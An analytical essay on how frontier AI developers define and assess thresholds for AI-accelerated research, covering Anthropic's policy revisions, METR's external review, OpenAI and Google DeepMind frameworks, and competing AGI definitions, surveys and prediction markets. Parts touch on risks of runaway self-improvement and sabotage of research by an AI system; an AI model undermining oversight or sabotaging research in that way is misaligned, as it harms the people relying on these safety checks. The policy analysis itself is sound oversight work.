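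Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is much harder to meet, though it was also the more natural one. Few people would have taken "two years of AI progress" in a year to mean that each researcher gets twice as much done, so Anthropic's claim that this was a clarification is fair.

The July revision addressed whether AI would meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, good ideas might become so hard to find that progress would halve without AI, while AI agents kept it at its old rate. The agents would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without them, but models would improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is supposed to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

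### How Anthropic judged models near the threshold

Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic tested autonomy partly with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 it replaced predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The change made the assessments more flexible but more dependent on the company's judgement.

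Staff opinion became an important part of that judgement. Anthropic surveyed heavy users of its coding agent about Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and the mean was that it more than tripled it. For Opus 4.6, according to its system card, none of 16 staff thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

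Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, zero out of 16 would be statistically compatible with about 17% of all staff thinking the model could replace a junior researcher. The respondents' employer would also have had extra duties if they had said yes, although they had no obvious personal reason to care about an additional safety document.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect without the entry-level threshold.

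METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in its first Risk Report, which the new policy requires every three to six months. METR concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

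METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument addressed only full automation. AI could make research much faster, and therefore more dangerous, long before it replaced every researcher. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

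### The August 2026 risk report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a fuller version it kept private, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

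METR's evaluators read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public wording was defensible as a description of the central estimate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to its threshold.

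METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while its models are still fairly safe. Admitting this promptly gives the company more time to prepare.

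### METR's assessment and Anthropic's filing in November

METR published the review on 5 November together with its independent assessment, which Anthropic had invited. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also studied data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

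The estimate of a doubling came mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given the other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

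Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times once METR included the newest internal models. Outsiders who could test only released models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

When METR included other developers' models in the trend, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from scoring the earlier models too low.

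METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica reports, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further in the next year. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but largely on evidence that isn't public. It thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

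METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since an account of how one company doubled its rate of progress could help others do the same. METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

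Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her case is strong but depends on some rounding. METR's best estimate of the acceleration was 1.9x, and the policy requires 2x. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and by November it was hard to argue that the company expected less than a doubling.

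Cotra thinks a doubling implies that AI is making individual researchers about ten times as productive, given that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Both figures are far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times for April to June, which in the simple model above would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. So either the agents improved enormously over the summer, the model is wrong, or the true acceleration is well below two. The staff reports are weak evidence for the first explanation, for the reasons METR gave in May.

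Anthropic changed its position within eight days that month. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in an S-1, the registration document for US securities regulators. It amended the S-1 on 2 November, adding what Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, calls "new AI safety text". In that week's filing, as Cotra quotes it, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. In another amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

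This is a legitimate use of the policy, which has counted expected acceleration since before the filing. It also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its August statement was wrong. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. Anthropic's admission is consistent with that concern, but with it the company also told prospective shareholders that it expected its products to improve very quickly.

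### What meeting the threshold requires

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its safety policy and later versions, many of the strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

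Crossing the research threshold still has some consequences under the current policy:

- If a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold, and its redactions hide information that matters for judging the risk, at least one outside organization must review the unredacted report and publish its comments.
- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
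- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them, and delay its own work if necessary.

The second and third duties require detailed knowledge of competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. OpenAI also reports rapid automation of its research, so Anthropic would find it hard to show that it was clearly alone in the lead. The outside review is therefore the most likely practical consequence, and METR had already reviewed part of the August report.

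Anthropic's policy applies these duties to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. But Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of models it expected to build, so it isn't clear whether any model it already has is highly capable or whether the duties begin with the next one. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should make this clearer.

Anthropic had also weakened the requirements attached to a threshold once before without changing the threshold's wording. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access. It reasoned, plausibly, that the main danger in automated research was sabotage by the AI system rather than theft of the model.

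### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

The first version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, was a beta from December 2023. It put research ability in a broad category called "model autonomy", along with abilities such as surviving and replicating without help. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category with two levels. Google DeepMind also has two levels in its Frontier Safety Framework.

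| Policy | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Fully automates entry-level research | Dramatically accelerates AI progress |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Replaces all its researchers, or doubles the rate of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
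| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Fully automates the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold. If an improvement that took 20 weeks in 2024 now took ten because of AI, that would be enough for Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's Critical level would require the same improvement in four weeks. At that level, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

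Google DeepMind's lower level became less precise over time. In May 2024, the company gave the example of algorithmic progress becoming three times as fast. By September 2025, the level required only a "substantial" acceleration that the model had already caused. Waiting for an acceleration to happen gives a company more certainty but less warning than acting on what it expects.

OpenAI's announcement of its research intern raises the question of whether GPT-6 Astra reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI rated GPT-5 below that level in August 2025. Kahn reports a "critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity, which OpenAI rates separately, but his account of the September announcements includes no self-improvement rating. The intern claim can still be compared with the definitions.

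OpenAI could consistently claim that Astra works at the level of an intern and deny that it matches a mid-career engineer, since an intern is less capable. Its figures on human intervention support this, because a good mid-career engineer would not need help with most half-day tasks. But the High level concerns usefulness to researchers, and someone who can run four mediocre assistants at once, day and night, might get as much from them as from one good engineer. OpenAI's definition of the intern also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The published evidence places Astra near the High level but does not show whether it reaches it.

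It was much further from Critical, which roughly describes recursive self-improvement (RSI). People still chose OpenAI's research priorities, and Kahn quotes the company as writing that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

Jakub Pachocki wants governments to make all three companies' policies mandatory, with outside auditors and public agencies enforcing them. If legislators did this without first agreeing on a definition, two companies whose research was speeding up at the same rate could face different obligations.

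### Whether Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid it

The timing supports the suspicion. Anthropic said on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence, and by 24 February it had removed that threshold. The replacement was much harder to reach, since a company could automate every junior researcher's job long before it doubled the rate of progress. The April and July revisions then excluded the two easiest ways of meeting the new wording. All three changes allowed a more capable model to stay under the threshold.

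Anthropic gained little from removing AI R&D-4 itself. Crossing that threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to write a case about misalignment risks, which it had already promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 the same day it said the model was below the threshold. The new policy includes a separate category for AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage, whether or not they can do a junior researcher's job.

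The old wording also had defects. "Entry-level research" describes a job that changes as soon as companies stop giving people the easy parts, and Anthropic could find no better test for it than asking a few of its staff. The speed of progress is closer to what makes automated research dangerous, because it determines how much time people have to react. METR's complaint that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration short of full automation supports measuring speed.

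Speed has also proved hard to measure. METR needed 11 weeks of privileged access to produce an estimate with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR used a different set of models. So the claim that the old threshold was unmeasurable is a weaker defence of replacing it than the claim that it missed the main risk.

Anthropic declared its new threshold met in November, less than nine months after introducing it, which suggests that it did not choose the threshold to avoid ever having to admit crossing it. The July revision did not help Anthropic avoid the threshold either, because it concerned steady or slowing progress and Anthropic's was accelerating. The February rewrite is more damaging to Anthropic because it also weakened what the company had to do at the threshold. Anthropic gave a public reason for this change, which may be correct, but the November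 announcement required far less of the company than it would have under the promises of 2025.

Anthropic could have added the speed measure and kept the entry-level threshold as an earlier warning with lighter duties. Its current policy suggests that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds." Anthropic could also report after each revision how its latest models would have fared under the previous wording. For example, readers would have learned in February that Opus 4.6 passed under both wordings, and could have checked in August whether that was still true.

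## How far the choice of definition moves the date

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all work. It worded the question in two ways, and the answers were 69 years apart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the gap surprising because the two wordings describe almost the same milestone.

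### Every task or every occupation

The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading AI venues. One version of the question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when it is feasible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both versions were told to ignore whether businesses would adopt the machines, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

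AI Impacts' two earlier surveys had produced similar gaps. The table gives the years by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the year 2138 as 122 years after the survey. To get each of these dates, AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. None of the dates is therefore the median of people's answers. The 2023 dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

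The gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every job better too, so the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents put it so much later, but suggest several possible reasons. The occupation group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work, or assumed that businesses had to adopt the machines, only when they read "occupations".

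Having to name a difficult job probably affected the respondents' answers, since it is easier to believe that machines will do "every task" before thinking of a specific job, such as surgeon. But the respondents weren't especially good at picking difficult jobs. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

Even with the same definition, the forecast date varied with how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

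The gaps between this survey's dates are more useful today than the dates themselves. For example, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Less than three years later, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and said that GPT-6 Astra had formalized and verified it.

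### A forecast with a condition attached

A more recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its definition of AGI has two requirements:

- A commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
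- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The institute compares the system with professionals' performance in 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard would rise as professionals used AI to improve their work, and a system might never meet it.

The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. But the institute asked for a date only on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. Experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same assumption. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the chances without it:

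| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. By this estimate, reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050, without the condition, gives a date about seven years too early.

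People were forecasting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, which is not quite the same as when AGI would arrive. A cautious panel might take years to agree, while the system was already doing people's jobs. The institute's article also describes AGI in two ways. A footnote requires a system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

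The same experts saw a 50% chance that an AI model would reach a narrower milestone by 2030, succeeding at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028. A company could loosely describe either this milestone or the institute's AGI as "AI that can do a professional's work", although the experts' dates for the two are 20 years apart.

### Google DeepMind's levels

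*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes measuring AGI by rating a system's performance and generality separately. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) through "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) up to "Superhuman". Generality is either narrow or general. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot that is mediocre at a wide range of tasks is general but has a low performance level.

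DeepMind's researchers placed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at "Emerging AGI" on their scale, according to a simplified copy of its table on the blog Zbigatron. By this definition, a weak form of AGI had already arrived by 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead says that the researchers considered the systems of the time "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level, but the table is probably a better guide to their view.

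The main objection to the scale is that it doesn't specify a set of tasks, so nobody can recalculate a rating. Two evaluators applying the scale correctly might rate the same chatbot differently, with one calling it Expert based on written exams and the other calling it Emerging based on month-long projects.

Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, is meant to fix this. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and work out what percentage of those people the system beats. The tasks would be kept private so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party would audit both the tasks and the results.

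This proposal would be much harder to manipulate than the 2023 scale, but it isn't ready to use. Its profiles are of hypothetical systems, and its researchers think current tests have large gaps in areas such as learning and attention. They also don't set a pass mark for AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need "further scrutiny". Because they would test a system together with its built-in tools, the same model could get different results with different software. The researchers compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

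### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues do set a pass mark for AGI, which is 100 points out of 100. Their definition splits the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten parts worth ten points each, based on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
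| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling the plot of a film or knowing whether baking bread takes longer than making a sandwich. Anyone can run the assessment by hand and replace a test when a better one becomes available. This makes the definition more durable than a fixed benchmark, but it also means two assessors could give the same model different scores.

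The main objection to the framework is that it weights all abilities equally, so a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could still score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement over single benchmarks, but asks whether such a system is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to the same framework by proposing a measure based on coherence. A simple alternative would be to score a system by its weakest ability, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

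The objection is a good reason to doubt the score as a measure of progress, but a weak reason to reject the definition. The weights affect only how close to AGI a system appears to be. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call a system with no long-term memory AGI, however well it did on everything else, because it could never reach 100%.

The choice of definition can move the projected date of AGI a lot. "A Definition of AGI" gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a total score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 57%. If the total kept rising at that pace, 30 points in 29 months, it would reach 100% in early 2029. But the score for storing memories did not rise at all, so extrapolating from it gives no date. This is a small example of Toner's argument that, because AI's abilities are uneven, different definitions of AGI will be met at different times.

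Nobody knows how well-educated adults would score on the framework. Burnell and colleagues cite it among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with people. A deaf professor would presumably lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, and plenty of people with degrees can't keep a musical beat, which is one of the tasks. Requiring 100% may therefore set a standard that many well-educated adults would fail.

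### Betting on an announcement

Prediction markets let people bet on future events. If a bet that pays $1 costs 12 cents, the price implies roughly a 12% chance of the event. Several markets have taken bets on AGI, but most pay out when a company says it has AGI.

| Event | Deadline | Market's probability | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027 | 15% | April |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027 | 12% | June |
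| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2030 | 44% | April |
| Any company announces AGI | Before 2030 | 71% | June |

The 12% figure comes from Polymarket, as listed in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* The others are from markets offered through Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet.

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source used to check this. The rules don't define AGI, so OpenAI could settle the bet with one sentence on its website. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* is stricter about wording. A company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. But a company could still meet these rules by making the claim, however weak its AI is.

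The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the following year. Bets on an announcement measure a company's willingness to call its technology AGI at least as much as they measure the technology. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought that AGI itself was equally likely to come before or after 2036.

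Brockman came close to triggering these rules in September 2026, but his personal opinion that "we're there" is probably not an official statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI. Under the shorter OpenAI rule, a trader could still argue that a public statement by the company's president counts as an announcement by the company. Huang's "AGI has arrived" wouldn't count, because he wasn't claiming that Nvidia had built it. No formal dispute over these bets seems to have followed.

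If one had, the outcome would have depended on the market. Kalshi has a staff member decide unclear cases, while Polymarket leaves them to a vote among owners of the cryptocurrency UMA, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their cryptocurrency, so everyone has a reason to vote the way they expect others to. ClearMarket also notes that the Polymarket bet relies on multiple news sources and has no rule for when they disagree.

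### Betting on abilities

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when an AI system will pass specified tests, one for "weakly general" AI and one with harder tests for "general" AI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second, so the harder tests added about three years.

The weaker question includes a mathematics exam for American school-leavers, a video game and a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The test must be of the kind that would win a system the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. The medal turned out to be a poor standard. Metaculus eventually resolved a question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". Under the rules in Metaculus (2023), if people disagree about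 whether a system is weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen will vote on it.

The harder question requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the computer
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
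- average at least 90% on a set of questions covering many academic subjects
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try

These rules appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies the Metaculus question. The system must also be integrated enough, for example, to describe its progress while it builds the car, so a company can't combine the achievements of several models. The AGI Society made the same distinction about Astra, because the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different, more capable OpenAI model.

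### What makes a milestone hard to redefine

A milestone is hard to redefine if its author sets the wording in advance, states a pass mark, names an outside judge and publishes failed attempts. The harder Metaculus question meets some of these conditions well and others poorly.

The wording of Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been mostly stable. The median forecast was April 2033 in February 2026 and April 2030 by late that year. If the rules stayed the same, forecasters chose an earlier date because they had changed their minds about AI. With a looser question, they might only have changed their minds about what AGI means.

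Manifold's copy of the rules requires at least 75% in every academic subject as well as the 90% average. The February copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the average, so Metaculus seems to have edited the rule at some point. A system that averaged 92% but scored 60% in law would pass under the February copy and fail under Manifold's. The change is small and may have had a good reason, but it shows why a question needs a public record of its edits.

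The pass marks are clear for the academic questions and the programming problems but much vaguer for the other two tests. The rules don't specify how many judges the computer must fool, and the robot only has to assemble the car "satisfactorily" or give a "sufficiently similar" demonstration. Burnell and colleagues warn that models may already have seen the answers to public tests, which would make even a clear pass mark less reliable.

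A committee of the question's author and two experts can settle the question by majority vote. Its members would be outsiders unless the author picked someone from an AI company. But the question can also resolve if a developer makes a "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria. This is an obvious loophole, though a smaller one than in the announcement markets, because the developer would have to claim that its system had passed these four tests rather than just say "we're there."

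The question's biggest weakness is that nobody has to publish failures, while a single success is enough for the Turing test and the model car. Suppose a robot assembles the car in only 5% of attempts. If its developer tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The developer could then release one impressive video of a robot that nearly always fails. A better rule would require the developer to announce the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them.

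Tests with precise rules may also fail to measure what people care about. A system that couldn't attach a small wheel would fail this question even if it could do most of the world's office work.
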